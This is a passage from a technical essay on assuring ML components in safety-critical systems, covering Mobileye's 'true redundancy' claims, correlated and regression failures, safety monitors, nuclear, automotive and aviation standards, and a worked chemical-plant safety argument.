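The test lengths follow from the rule for failure-free tests. Showing at 95% confidence that one subsystem fails no more than once in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours, or 300 hours for each of 100 cars. Showing directly that the complete system fails no more than once in 100 million hours takes about 300 million. These figures match the "tens of thousands" and "hundreds of millions" on Mobileye's website. (Some of Weast's conversions are wrong. For example, 10 million hours at 30 mph is 300 million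 miles, not 30 billion. The errors don't affect the main argument.)

Without independence, the separate tests support a claim of no better than one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours. Weast puts human drivers at one injury crash in about 50,000 hours. To meet the goal of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, the radar–lidar subsystem may fail in at most 1 of every 1,000 hours in which the camera subsystem fails. Observing enough camera failures to show this would take about 30 million hours of driving, as long as testing the complete system against the goal.

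The result also depends on the unit of time. If Weast had counted failures per minute instead of per hour, the same assumption would have given one joint failure in 6 billion hours instead of 100 million. A proper calculation has to include how long each failure lasts, since two brief failures half an hour apart do not leave the car blind.

Mobileye had published a more careful version of the mathematics in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). That design has three subsystems and goes by the majority. The paper does not assume full independence. It assumes that any two subsystems fail together at most *c* times as often as they would if they were independent. The calculation then has three steps:

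1. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most *p*, any given pair misses it with probability at most *cp*².
2. The majority is wrong only if at least one pair is wrong. There are three pairs, so the probability of a miss is at most 3*cp*².
3. The same bound applies to ghosts, which are dangers that the system detects but that do not exist. The total is therefore at most 6*cp*².

The paper concludes that about 100,000 examples can replace a billion for a target of one dangerous mistake in a billion hours. But when *p* is 1 in 100,000, the bound meets this target only if *c* is below about 1.7. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, joint failures were about 35 times as common as the product of two versions' failure rates would predict. Their software was very different, but the figure shows how hard the condition is to meet.

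The paper defends the assumption by comparing how sensors fail. Radar works in bad weather but reacts to irrelevant metal objects, whereas cameras have the opposite weakness. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but according to the paper it should make the camera miss objects and the lidar report ghosts. These differences are a good reason to expect some diversity, but they do not show that *c* is below 1.7. The comparison also leaves out causes of failure unrelated to sensor type, such as a child hidden behind a van or a hazard missing from the requirements. Mobileye's two subsystems also share a model of safe driving distances, so a wrong assumption in that model could affect both.

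Critics have focused on independence. Yoshida (2018), in *Can Mobileye Validate 'True Redundancy'?*, asked how anyone could validate such a system when Mobileye's test cars began running in Jerusalem. An article on MacSurfer objected that different strengths and weaknesses do not make failures uncorrelated, and that correlated failures would invalidate the calculation. It also quoted Philip Koopman, who praised Mobileye for stating its assumptions openly but doubted that lidar and radar would be as independent as the company assumed. Their independence from each other matters less in the two-subsystem design, where they share a channel, but the same doubt applies to whether that channel is independent of the camera channel.

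The comparison with phones is also weak because the owner of two phones can tell which one has crashed, while a subsystem that has missed a pedestrian may appear to be working normally. To benefit from the product, the car has to respond whenever either subsystem detects a danger, so it also responds to both subsystems' false detections. Weast considers such braking uncomfortable but not dangerous as long as following drivers keep a safe distance. The 2017 paper takes the risk more seriously because braking hard at high speed for no reason can cause a rear-end collision.

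Mobileye's development method initially made it difficult to measure how often its two subsystems fail together. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two separate fleets, one with only cameras and the other with only radar and lidar. Cars in different fleets do not meet the same pedestrian at the same moment, so their records can't show how often both subsystems miss the same pedestrian. According to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mobileye AVs integrate True Redundancy sensor suite for hands-free operation in Israel* (2022), Mobileye later put both subsystems into the same vehicles. None of these documents reports how often the subsystems failed together, yet in August 2026 Mobileye's website still included the claim of a much lighter validation burden.

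The design still has advantages. With two complete models, the car does not depend on a single classification the way Uber's car did in Tempe. Testing the subsystems separately is also a good way to find out how reliable each one is, but it can't establish their joint failure rate.

### What operating data can reveal

Once both channels run in the same vehicle, operators can compare them on every journey. They can also track safety performance indicators, which are operational measurements compared with limits from the safety argument. If the argument assumes that the guard has to intervene no more than once in 1,000 hours, a fleet that drives 10,000 hours should record at most about ten interventions. If it records 20, the assumption is probably wrong, because a count that high would occur less than 1% of the time if the assumption were true. Operators can discover this long before there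 are enough accidents to measure an accident rate.

Disagreements between channels are useful in the same way. Each one shows that at least one channel was wrong, and an engineer who works out which can learn about its weaknesses. But the number of disagreements says little about joint failures:

| | Failure rate of each channel | Channels disagree | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in a million |
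| Correlation of 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Better channels, independent failures | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4 million |
| Always fail together | 1 in 1,000 | Never | 1 in 1,000 |

If an operator sees the number of disagreements fall by half, the channels may have improved or may have become more dependent on each other. In the table, the joint failure rates for these two cases differ by a factor of about 2,000.

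Ecologists estimate how many animals they have missed by comparing two counts, and an operator could try the same method. Suppose both channels detect the same 10,000 pedestrians, the camera alone detects another 100, and the radar–lidar channel alone detects another 50. The estimated number of pedestrians missed by both is 100 × 50 / 10,000, or 0.5. This assumes that the channels miss people independently. If both tend to miss people in dark clothing at night, the true number could be much higher, and the operator couldn't tell from the three counts.

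Counting harmless errors can also make the channels look more independent than they are. Suppose the camera channel makes 1,000 harmless errors and ten dangerous ones, and the radar–lidar channel shares only the ten dangerous ones. The channels then share about 1% of the camera's errors but all of its dangerous ones. Weast proposes counting a sensing failure only if it could prevent the car from responding properly to a danger, so overlooking an object 50 metres from the road would not count. The same rule is sensible for measuring overlap.

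Near misses can reveal some joint failures, but only if something records them. If neither channel detects a pedestrian and the pedestrian jumps out of the way, the car's log will not show the near miss. The guard's log likewise includes only the hazards that the guard detected. A fall in interventions may therefore mean that the primary system has improved or that the guard's sensor has become less sensitive.

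To find joint failures, the operator needs another way to know where pedestrians were. Reviewers can watch a random sample of recordings, or a roadside sensor can track the same pedestrians. Engineers can also check the car's earlier data. If both channels first detect a pedestrian at 20 metres, the engineers can work out where that person was a few seconds earlier and whether either channel should have detected them then. Each method misses some cases, such as a person who never appears in any recording.

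Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many of the worst recent failures came from unexpected interactions between components that all met their requirements. In such a failure, two channels may agree and record no error.

### What retraining can break

Developers retrain ML components often, usually because the new version is better on average. In the TIGARS project, Bloomfield and colleagues compared a network before and after retraining and found that it had also lost some of its earlier abilities. They use the name "regression faults", after a term from conventional software testing, for inputs that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong.

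The network classified internet sessions as clean or part of an attack. The researchers trained it on 40% of a large public dataset, retrained it with another 40% added, and tested both versions on the remaining 170,603 sessions. Accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the new version misclassified 784 sessions that the old one had classified correctly.

Going by the rounded accuracies, the old version made about 3,900 errors and the new one about 1,700. Retraining therefore corrected about 3,000 errors and introduced 784. The introduced errors were less than 0.5% of the test set but nearly half of the new version's errors. Bloomfield and colleagues also found regression faults in ensembles, although retraining improved the ensembles on average too.

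A regression fault can create a joint failure with a channel that has not changed. The researchers give the example of a car that measures distance with a camera network and a lidar. If the network loses its ability to work in situations where the lidar fails, both channels fail in those situations.

Suppose, with invented numbers for the lidar, that engineers test both channels on 100,000 demands. The lidar fails on 500 and the old network on 2,300, with both failing on ten. Retraining reduces the network's failures to 1,000, of which 460 are new, much as in the experiment. Even if retraining corrects all ten joint failures, the pair will fail five times as often as before if 50 of the new failures fall on demands where the lidar also fails. This can happen even though the network's own failures have fallen by more than half and the lidar has not changed.

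Bloomfield and colleagues did not test whether this happens in a vehicle. They say only that their results do not rule it out, and that no theory yet guarantees that the benefits of retraining outweigh regression faults. An experiment on internet traffic does show that a rise in average accuracy is not evidence that the old joint failure rate still holds, though it can't show how common regression faults are in road scenes.

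This weakens Mobileye's claim that engineers can validate updates to each subsystem on a much smaller data set. Testing an updated subsystem alone shows how reliable it is, but not whether it has started to fail where the other one fails. Engineers can check for this more directly by keeping a list of demands that the old version handled correctly and the other, unchanged subsystem did not. Any error the new version makes on that list is a new joint failure. If it makes none on 300 representative examples, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 1% of such demands, although the list can't include demands that nobody has recorded.

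### A better controller with a less useful monitor

Retraining the controller can also reduce the value of a guard, even one that uses no ML, because the guard's success depends on which hazards the controller creates. Developers sometimes estimate a guarded vehicle's accident rate by multiplying how often the controller creates a hazard by the proportion of hazards the guard fails to deal with. This needs far less testing than measuring accidents directly. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this solution illusory because developers can't reuse the guard's result for every new controller.

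The researchers tested this in the CARLA driving simulator. They trained a neural network to drive by trial and error and saved five versions of it at successive stages of training. The monitor, which stayed the same throughout, used conventional software and a simulated lidar to track obstacles and trigger emergency braking.

Each version drove 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations. The car first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then repeated each crash exactly, but allowed emergency braking during the last two seconds. The monitor's coverage is the proportion of these crashes that it prevented.

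The table compares the second version with the fifth, which was the safest when driving alone:

| Traffic | Crashes per km, controller alone | Coverage of the monitor | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
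| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The controller became safer at every level of traffic, but the complete vehicle, which includes the monitor, became less safe. In the worst case, traffic with twice as many vehicles, the monitor failed to prevent 25 of every 100 crashes that the second version of the controller would have caused alone. The fifth version would have caused only 74 crashes for every 100 caused by the second, but the monitor failed to prevent about 30 of them, so the complete vehicle had 18% more crashes.

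Terrosi and colleagues explain that the controller had learned to avoid many of the hazards the monitor could deal with. The remaining hazards were harder for the monitor too. Reusing the monitor's coverage from the second version would have underestimated the fifth version's accident rate by 39%, averaged over all four traffic levels.

The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often. The researchers acknowledge this and note that the simulated car was far less safe than any real product. The results come from a single course of training, and the paper gives no margins of error. The 4% rise in normal traffic could be due to chance, though the fall in coverage was large at every level. The car was still safer with the fifth version than with the first, so training did not make it steadily worse.

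The monitor also raised frequent false alarms, in 0.4% to 1% of the simulation steps that needed no intervention. At ten steps a second, that would be one every 10 to 25 seconds if they were evenly spread. The experiment ignored any crashes that braking for a false alarm might cause, so a real vehicle with this monitor could have done worse.

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to assess the controller and monitor together whenever the ML changes. This becomes harder as the controller improves. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor prevents at least 99% of crashes requires it to handle about 300 hazards without a miss. If the controller creates one hazard in 10,000 hours, collecting that many takes three million hours of driving. Simulation is faster, but the new controller has to do the simulated driving. Replaying hazards from an older controller shows only how well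 the monitor handles mistakes that the controller used to make.

A guard with a complete proof, as in the Simplex architecture, is much less affected by this problem, because the proof remains valid whatever the primary system learns. The pnp in the product bound also remains valid, because it depends only on the guard. After retraining, the assessor can keep the guard's pnp and measure only the new pfd of the ML channel, provided that the proof covers every state the new version can cause and the two channels still share nothing that could make both fail.

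## What do regulators and standards accept?

Regulators and standards bodies accept a conventional guard as a reason to demand less of the ML component, and several allow that component a lower safety rating. They are much more cautious about treating two complex channels as independent, and none appears to give numerical credit for using two diverse ML components. Their documents range from official policy to research that no regulator has adopted.

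### Britain's limits on claims for software

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes guides for its inspectors. These are guidance, not law, so an operator may justify a different approach. Under ONR's *Safety systems* (2024), the diversity that inspectors expect depends on the combined pfd that the safety systems must achieve against a fault:

| Combined pfd needed | What inspectors expect |
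|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or higher, for faults the plant need not be designed to withstand | One good single-channel system |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | At least two redundant means, with little risk of common-cause failure compared with the claim |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Redundant means that are also diverse, and a detailed analysis of common-cause failure |
| Below 1 in a million | More redundant and diverse systems and stricter analysis, or preferably a design that doesn't depend on so low a figure |

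ONR intends this as a sliding scale. Without diversity, it normally accepts claims no better than 1 in 10,000, and it wants a reason for leaving diversity out if the claim is better than 1 in 1,000.

ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) gives 1 in 10,000 as the lowest probability of failure on demand (pfd) that current techniques can justify for a single software system. Under the guide, an operator should claim no better than about 3 in 10 until it has made a robust case for a lower figure. The guide makes no exception for ML, so an ML safety system would also start from about 3 in 10.

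The Sizewell B power station needed a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10 million from its two protection systems together. ONR breaks this down as 1 in 1,000 for the primary system, which used software, and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary one. The justification relied on the secondary system being simple hardware, which fails mostly at random, for example when a part wears out. Such failures don't depend on how difficult a demand is, so multiplying the two figures is easier to defend than it would be for two programs that receive the same inputs. This argument still doesn't cover design faults in the hardware, for which the product bound would need a probability of non-perfection (pnp).

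ONR says it "remains an open question despite significant research" whether anyone can show that two complex computer-based systems are independent enough for their reliability claims to be multiplied. If a plant needs a pfd below 1 in 10,000 and a failure could release large amounts of radioactive material, inspectors currently expect a simple hardware-based secondary system. ONR may accept two diverse computer-based systems as a special case, but the operator must then examine all the relevant scientific and technical issues, review precedents, obtain an independent assessment of everything that could cause a common failure, and review the case periodically as research develops. ONR does not set a formula for how much reliability the operator can then claim for the combined systems.

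ONR also treats chips programmed in a hardware description language the same way as software, so a designer can't get a "non-computer" backup just by moving the guard's program from an ordinary processor to one of these chips.

ONR's rules on systems that share parts would matter more to many ML designs than its rules on diversity. If the operator can't show that a safety system is independent of the fault it protects against, ONR allows no credit for it. A guard on the same computer as the ML controller could fall under this rule, because one computer failure could both create the hazard and disable the guard. If a safety system shares parts with another system whose failure would not cause the hazard, the claim for the safety system should normally be no better than 1 in 10.

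These rules also limit the value of an ML middle layer that reduces how often the last layer has to act. ONR is wary of operators who combine small claims for several low-integrity systems. If three such layers each have a pfd of 0.3, multiplying these gives about 1 in 37, but under the guide the combined claim should be no better than about 1 in 10. The layers may do better in practice, but the operator can't count on it when working out how reliable the shutdown system must be.

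### American policy on common-cause failure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) starts from the assumption that a hidden software fault could disable every copy of a digital protection system at once. Its policy dates from 1993 and has four parts:

1. The applicant assesses the defence in depth and diversity of the proposed design.
2. For each event in the plant's accident analysis, the applicant assumes that a common-cause failure occurs and works out the consequences using realistic assumptions.
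3. If the failure could disable a safety function, the applicant provides a diverse means of performing the same function or another one that gives adequate protection. The applicant must explain why the same fault is unlikely to affect it.
4. The main control room has displays and manual controls that are independent of the safety computers and different from them.

The diverse means in the third part need not be a full safety system if its quality is good enough. In 2023 the Commission widened the policy so that applicants can also use risk analysis to justify measures other than diversity. NRC staff included this option in their 2024 review guidance, BTP 7-19 Revision 9.

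In this process, crediting diversity reduces what the applicant still has to analyse. NEI (2021), a draft guide by the American industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, describes three ways Revision 8 of BTP 7-19 let an applicant remove a common-cause failure from further consideration. The first was diversity within the system. Another was testing every possible combination of inputs and internal states, which is feasible for a very simple device but not for a network that reads camera images.

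NUREG/CR-7007, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory wrote for the NRC in 2010, helps applicants decide how much diversity is enough. It describes three strategies:

- Different technologies, such as analogue and digital equipment.
- Different approaches within one technology, such as a microprocessor and a programmable chip.
- Different designs within one approach, such as two kinds of microprocessor.

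Each strategy then adds differences in, for example, the signals measured, manufacturers, development teams and software. The report includes a scoring method based on how the nuclear industry and others have combined such differences. The score compares a design with established practice and can't be used as a probability of joint failure. It also doesn't measure whether two networks have learned the same mistake. Two ML models with different suppliers and processors could therefore score well and still fail on the same images.

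The two countries also differ on the second strategy. An American applicant can argue that a programmable chip is diverse from a microprocessor, whereas a British inspector following ONR's guide would treat both as software-based.

### Nuclear regulators on AI

None of these rules was written with ML in mind. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), discusses how existing principles might apply to AI. According to its disclaimer, the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. If one regulator accepts a use of AI, the others are free to reject it.

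The regulators sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. In the most demanding group, where failures are serious and people can't check the output in time, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to deal with its failures. The regulators expect diversity, redundancy and separation to remain useful, and recommend pairing AI with the simplest technology that can stop an unknown failure from causing harm.

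CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC say that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, so the integrity of the whole system may have to come from its architecture. Taken literally, this would rule out the product bound, which needs a measured pfd for the ML channel. The statement is too strong for a component with a narrow task and a clear definition of failure, since testing it on enough representative demands can put an upper limit on its pfd. The statement is reasonable for most proposed uses of AI, where nobody can be sure that the tests are representative.

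They also describe how AI with no safety function can still weaken a plant's defences. For example, an AI system might recommend less maintenance on a nuclear power station's turbine. The turbine may then have more unexpected shutdowns, which make the reactor shut down too and put more demands on its safety systems. An operator who assessed only the AI's direct effects would miss this risk.

### Three claims about AI failure

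In March 2026 the consultancy Adelard completed two reports for ONR. Adelard describes both as research, and neither is an ONR position. In the first, Adelard suggests three claims that an operator may make about hazards from an AI component:

- *The system can tolerate the failure.* Whatever the AI does, the rest of the system will not turn it into a hazard. This may hold because the AI has no influence on safety, or because physical limits make every possible output safe.
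- *Other parts of the system prevent the hazard.* The AI could cause harm on its own, but guards or people will detect the failure and step in.
- *The benefit justifies the risk.* A failure could cause harm, but the AI prevents or reduces greater risks, so the overall risk is as low as reasonably practicable, which is the usual test in British safety law.

One system may need all three, because different hazards call for different claims. ONR has not announced that it will accept any of them as sufficient.

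The first claim can be harder to support than it looks, because an operator may act on a wrong conclusion from an AI tool that only analyses a plant's logs and can't shut anything down itself. Adelard therefore wants a careful demonstration that the AI is independent of the safety functions, and this must cover the AI's effect on people.

A conventional guard supports the second claim if it meets the conditions for assuring it separately from the AI.

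The third claim is the weakest basis for a numerical safety target, because it requires comparing two risks and the regulators doubt that anyone can quantify one of them. It is more convincing when the difference between the risks is obvious. The three regulators give the example of an AI system that handles dangerous material in a glove box, a sealed container that people normally reach into through built-in gloves. If the AI is very unlikely to damage the container, the reduction in workers' radiation doses could clearly outweigh the risk of damage.

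In its second report, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), the consultancy proposes a rough rating for AI systems. It depends on how much a failure would affect safety functions and whether a conventional monitor or a person could easily detect it:

| Effect of an AI failure on safety functions | Failures easy to detect | Failures hard to detect |
|---|---|---|
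| None | Low | Low |
| Minor | Low | Medium |
| Significant | Medium | High |

A good guard can therefore lower the rating by one step, but it can't make a safety-critical use of AI low-risk. Adelard left failure frequency out of the table because it may be hard to determine for ML. One of Adelard's questions for further research is how much guards and monitors can reduce risk.

It recommends starting with systems that have little effect on safety, such as tools that predict when parts need maintenance. A later stage would include AI that can shut down a plant, provided a conventional system or a person backs it up. Adelard's plan places the first acceptance of ML in low-integrity applications in its second phase, and Adelard considers the nuclear industry still early in the first.

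ONR's existing approach to evidence would also need work. It combines "production excellence" with independent confidence-building measures, but *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), an earlier research report by Adelard for ONR, found at least three ways to interpret the combination. Each part could be a complete assessment that justifies the system on its own, the second could concentrate on weaknesses that the first revealed, or the first could cover the development process and the second the product. The interpretation affects how much the two parts share, and so how much extra confidence the second gives. It is also unclear what a "complete" check of the finished software would mean for a neural network whose specification lies partly in its training data.

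The 2021 report also warns that a rule favouring diverse software can be good policy on average without showing that a particular system has benefited.

### Splitting a safety requirement in a car

ISO 26262, whose second edition appeared in 2018, is the car industry's main standard for faults in electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how well the driver could control it. The resulting automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) runs from A, the least demanding, to D. The rating below A is QM, for "quality management", which requires no special safety measures.

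The standard doesn't require diversity everywhere, but it gives designers an incentive to use it. They can split one requirement between two independent elements, each with a lower rating than the original:

| Original rating | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C and A; B and B; D and QM |
| C | B and A; C and QM |
| B | A and A; B and QM |
| A | A and QM |

Engineers call this ASIL decomposition, and each element must be able to meet the original safety requirement by itself. Suppose the requirement is to brake for a pedestrian and is rated D. With the split into D and QM, an ML detector could be rated QM if a conventional guard were rated D. But the guard would then have to detect the pedestrian without the ML detector, and conventional sensing is often too crude for that. The split works much better for a requirement such as limiting steering force, which a conventional guard can check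 in full.

A designer could instead propose two ML detectors, each rated B. The ratings describe how rigorous the development must be, so giving each detector a B doesn't imply multiplying their failure rates. The targets for random hardware failures and the work of integrating the two detectors stay at the level of the original D.

To use any of these splits, engineers must carry out a dependent-failure analysis. This covers common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which a fault in one element makes the other fail. Engineers look for plausible causes such as shared power supplies, shared input data, identical parts, heat or vibration, and errors introduced by the same tools or people. They must show that a safety measure adequately controls each cause. Installing two copies of the same software is not normally enough, because both contain the same faults.

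This analysis suits a guard and a primary system that share a few identifiable parts. It is less convincing for two ML detectors, because joint failures of ML models often have no identifiable cause, as the comparisons of language models showed. Engineers could find no remaining shared cause and still be wrong to treat the detectors as independent. Measuring how often the detectors fail together would be better evidence, but the standard does not require a specific figure.

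ISO 26262 also deals with malfunctions, but an ML detector can miss a pedestrian even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards from such limitations, but has no equivalent of ISO 26262's table of splits.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full international standard. It adds requirements for the data, training and monitoring of AI components, and for an assurance argument that brings the evidence together. Redundancy and monitoring can be part of that argument, but the developer has to justify how much they contribute.

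UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition came out in 2023, leaves even more to the assurance case. It lists hazards, design issues and kinds of evidence, including common-cause failures and the limits of ML, that the developer must address or justify omitting. It also requires independent assessment and performance indicators that show during operation whether the argument still holds. It sets no pass mark for safety and no fixed credit for a second channel, so two developers could claim very different credit for similar designs.

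### Run-time assurance and ML in aviation

The aviation standard ASTM F3269, revised in 2021, covers aircraft systems in which a conventional monitor checks a component that nobody can fully assure. Such a system has a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions and a "complex function", which may use ML. The monitor and the recovery functions must be reliable enough for the hazard, and the complex function can then meet a lower standard. Cofer and colleagues followed ASTM F3269 in their taxiing demonstration.

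The credit therefore comes from a trusted guard rather than from two equal channels. The developer has to show that the monitor detects trouble early enough for recovery, and that a failure of the complex function can't disable the monitor, the switch or the recovery. ASTM F3269 is an industry standard, so it counts towards certification only if the aviation authority accepts it for the aircraft concerned.

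Under ARP4754, a broader aviation industry guideline, designers can also split a safety requirement between functions. Development assurance levels run from A, the strictest, to E. For a failure that could destroy an aircraft, designers can develop one of two suitably independent functions to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B. As with cars, they have to justify the independence of the functions and of their development.

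The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more restrictive about ML. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, it expected to limit applications in which the ML itself would need level A or B. It also ruled out lowering the assurance levels of items inside an ML component. Developers could apparently still use a level A guard to reduce the demands on an ML function as a whole, but could not split the requirement again between two networks inside that function. In November 2025 EASA published a more detailed proposal for public comment, NPA 2025-07, on how applicants might show that AI is trustworthy. Both documents show what the agency is considering, but neither is binding.

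### General industry

The 2010 edition of the industrial standard IEC 61508 offers the simplest way to give ML a lower rating. If a separate and independent safety system protects against the controller's failures, the controller need not count as a safety-related system. The assessor must then justify the dangerous failure rate assumed for the controller, and cannot claim a rate lower than one in 100,000 hours. If the ML controller meets that figure and the safety system has a pfd of 1 in 1,000, the safety system will fail to stop a dangerous controller failure about once in 100 million hours. Multiplying these figures is valid as long as the pfd applies to the hazards that this controller creates, and retraining may change those hazards.

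IEC 61508 also lets engineers combine two elements that are each suitable for a given safety integrity level (SIL) and treat the pair as one level better. The elements must be sufficiently independent, and the hazard must be possible only when both contain a fault. Engineers may take this step only once. Two elements suitable for SIL 2 can therefore support SIL 3, which requires a pfd between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Each level corresponds to a factor of ten in the pfd, whereas multiplying two pfds of 1 in 1,000 would give 1 in a million.

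The experiments with contest programs suggest that a credit of one level is cautious for conventional software. It could be far too generous for ML, since adding a second object detector only halved the errors in Nagao and Machida's tests.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, discusses how to use AI together with functional safety standards such as IEC 61508. It divides AI technology into three classes:

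- Class I: engineers can apply the existing safety standards.
- Class II: the existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can make up for the gaps.
- Class III: no known set of methods is sufficient.

It also distinguishes AI that makes decisions within a safety function from AI that engineers use during development or keep separate from safety functions. A conventional supervisor can move a design towards the less demanding uses. The document is a technical report, so it contains no requirements that a product could comply with. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a three-part technical specification meant to include requirements.

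### How the sectors compare

| Sector | Is diversity required? | What credit does it earn? | What proof of independence is needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear | Expected for a combined pfd below 1 in 10,000, usually with one non-computer system | Claims may multiply if the second system is simple hardware; case by case for two computer systems | Separation, no shared services, and a detailed common-cause analysis |
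| American nuclear | Required if a common-cause failure would disable a safety function, unless other measures are justified | The applicant can stop analysing that failure | An explanation of why the same fault is unlikely to affect both |
| Road vehicles | No, but it allows lower ratings | A requirement rated D can become B and B, or D and QM | A dependent-failure analysis |
| Aviation | Depends on the failure and the design | Lower assurance levels for some functions, with restrictions for ML | Independent functions and development; a guard that works when the complex function fails |
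| General industry | Depends on the safety level and the design | An unrated controller behind a separate safety system, or one SIL for two independent elements | A common-cause analysis |

The sectors differ most in what they call independence. In the American nuclear process and in car safety, engineers mainly argue that they have found and controlled the plausible shared causes of failure. British inspectors also ask whether the argument is strong enough to justify multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities, and so far they have not accepted such multiplication as a general rule for two complex computer-based systems. None of the sectors routinely requires engineers to measure how often the two channels fail together. Leaving this out may be reasonable for a simple guard with its own sensors, but it is a serious gap for two ML channels.

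A developer with two diverse ML components can therefore describe the diversity in the assurance case, but shouldn't expect a regulator to accept a figure obtained by multiplying their failure rates. IEC 61508's extra level comes closest to a fixed numerical credit. To claim it, the developer would have to show that each ML component is good enough for the lower level and that the two are sufficiently independent. A conventional guard avoids both problems if it can detect the hazard.

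## What would a full argument look like for one controller?

The example here is an invented chemical plant in which a reaction heats a vessel and coolant carries the heat away. An ML controller sets the coolant flow. The plant's numbers are also invented, and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

### The claim and the three layers

The vessel is safe up to 200°C. The top claim is that a plant exceeds this temperature less than once in 1,000 years on average. Three layers support the claim:

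| Layer | What it does | Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML controller | Keeps the vessel near 160°C with as little pumping as possible | With the limitation function, it lets the vessel reach 180°C only about once in ten years | Operating logs |
| Limitation function, in conventional software | Stops the coolant valve from closing too far or too fast, with stricter limits when the vessel is hot | The valve always stays within the limits | Proof of the code, tests of the valve |
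| Hardwired trip, with relays and no software | Cuts off the supply of chemicals at 180°C | It almost always acts, and early enough | Proof of the logic, regular tests of the hardware |

The assessor makes no separate claim about how reliable the ML is. The limitation function restricts how fast the valve closes but not how fast it opens, because a limit on opening could delay the response to a real emergency. Adelard lists a similar arrangement as a possible nuclear application of AI, with hard limits constraining an AI controller and conventional monitors checking its decisions.

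The proof for the trip assumes the worst possible behaviour from the other two layers. With the coolant valve fully closed, the vessel heats up by at most 4°C a minute. The sensor may read 3°C too low, the vessel can gain 2°C in the half minute the trip takes to act, and it can gain another 8°C after the chemicals stop. The temperature therefore peaks at no more than 180 + 3 + 2 + 8 = 193°C.

Engineers also have to consider sequences of commands. Too much cooling can slow the reaction so that unreacted chemicals build up, and these may later react all at once. The limit of 4°C a minute has to hold in that case too.

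### From operating logs to an accident rate

Ten identical plants have each run the same version of the controller for three years. In these 30 plant-years the trip has had to act three times, so the demand rate is about 0.1 per plant per year. Neither the controller nor the limitation function prevented these three demands, so the count already includes their joint failures and nobody has to assume that the two fail independently.

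Multiplying separate figures could have given a very different answer. Suppose the controller made 60 dangerous requests in the 30 plant-years, and the limitation function had failed to handle 1 in 100 hazards in its own tests. Multiplying these figures would give an expected 0.6 demands on the trip instead of three. The difference may arise because an unusually reactive batch of chemicals both misleads the controller and needs more coolant than the limitation function's minimum provides.

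For the trip, suppose the logic has a pnp of 1 in 1,000 and the hardware a pfd of 1 in 10,000. The product bound allows the assessor to multiply the demand rate by the pnp. Multiplying it by the hardware's pfd is also reasonable if the relays fail at random. The accident rate is then at most

0.1 × (1/1,000 + 1/10,000) = 0.00011 a year,

or 1.1 in 10,000. This is about nine times better than the target.

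Three events are a small sample, however. If the true demand rate were 0.26 a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing three or fewer demands in 30 plant-years. The accident rate would then be 2.9 in 10,000 a year, which still meets the target. Doubling the data to six demands in 60 plant-years would lower this cautious figure only to 2.2 in 10,000.

Doubt about the pnp matters more, because the pnp rests on judgement. If the right pnp for the logic were 1 in 100, the accident rate would be 10.1 in 10,000 a year, just over the target. An assessor with time to spare should therefore have someone check the trip's specification again before waiting another three years for logs.

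### One temperature sensor for all three layers

The sum also depends on nothing being able to defeat all three layers at once, a claim that is easy to leave out. In the assurance-case templates by Bloomfield and colleagues, this would be a side claim. Each step of an argument has one, to explain why the smaller claims are enough to support the larger one.

Suppose all three layers use the same temperature sensor, and that once in 1,000 years it sticks at a normal reading while the vessel heats up. The controller then supplies too little coolant, the limitation function does not tighten its limits, and the trip does not act. If every such failure causes an accident, the sensor adds 10 in 10,000 a year to the original 1.1. The total of 11.1 in 10,000 exceeds the target, and the sensor accounts for 90% of it. Making the trip's logic perfect would lower the total only to 10.1. If only one in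 five of these failures caused an accident, the sensor would still contribute more than everything else combined.

The logs would probably give no warning, since there is a 97% chance that 30 plant-years contain no such failure.

If the trip has its own sensor, a misleading failure of the controller's sensor is one more demand on the trip, which raises the demand rate only from 0.1 to 0.101 a year. The trip's sensor can also stick, at a rate of once in 1,000 years, but this causes an accident only if a demand arrives before someone notices. With yearly checks, a stuck sensor goes unnoticed for six months on average. This adds 5 in 10,000 to the trip's chance of failing on a demand, bringing it to 16 in 10,000.

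| Temperature sensing | Accidents per 10,000 plant-years |
|---|---|
| Sensor failures ignored | 1.1 |
| One sensor for all three layers | 11.1 |
| Separate sensor for the trip, checked yearly | 1.6 |
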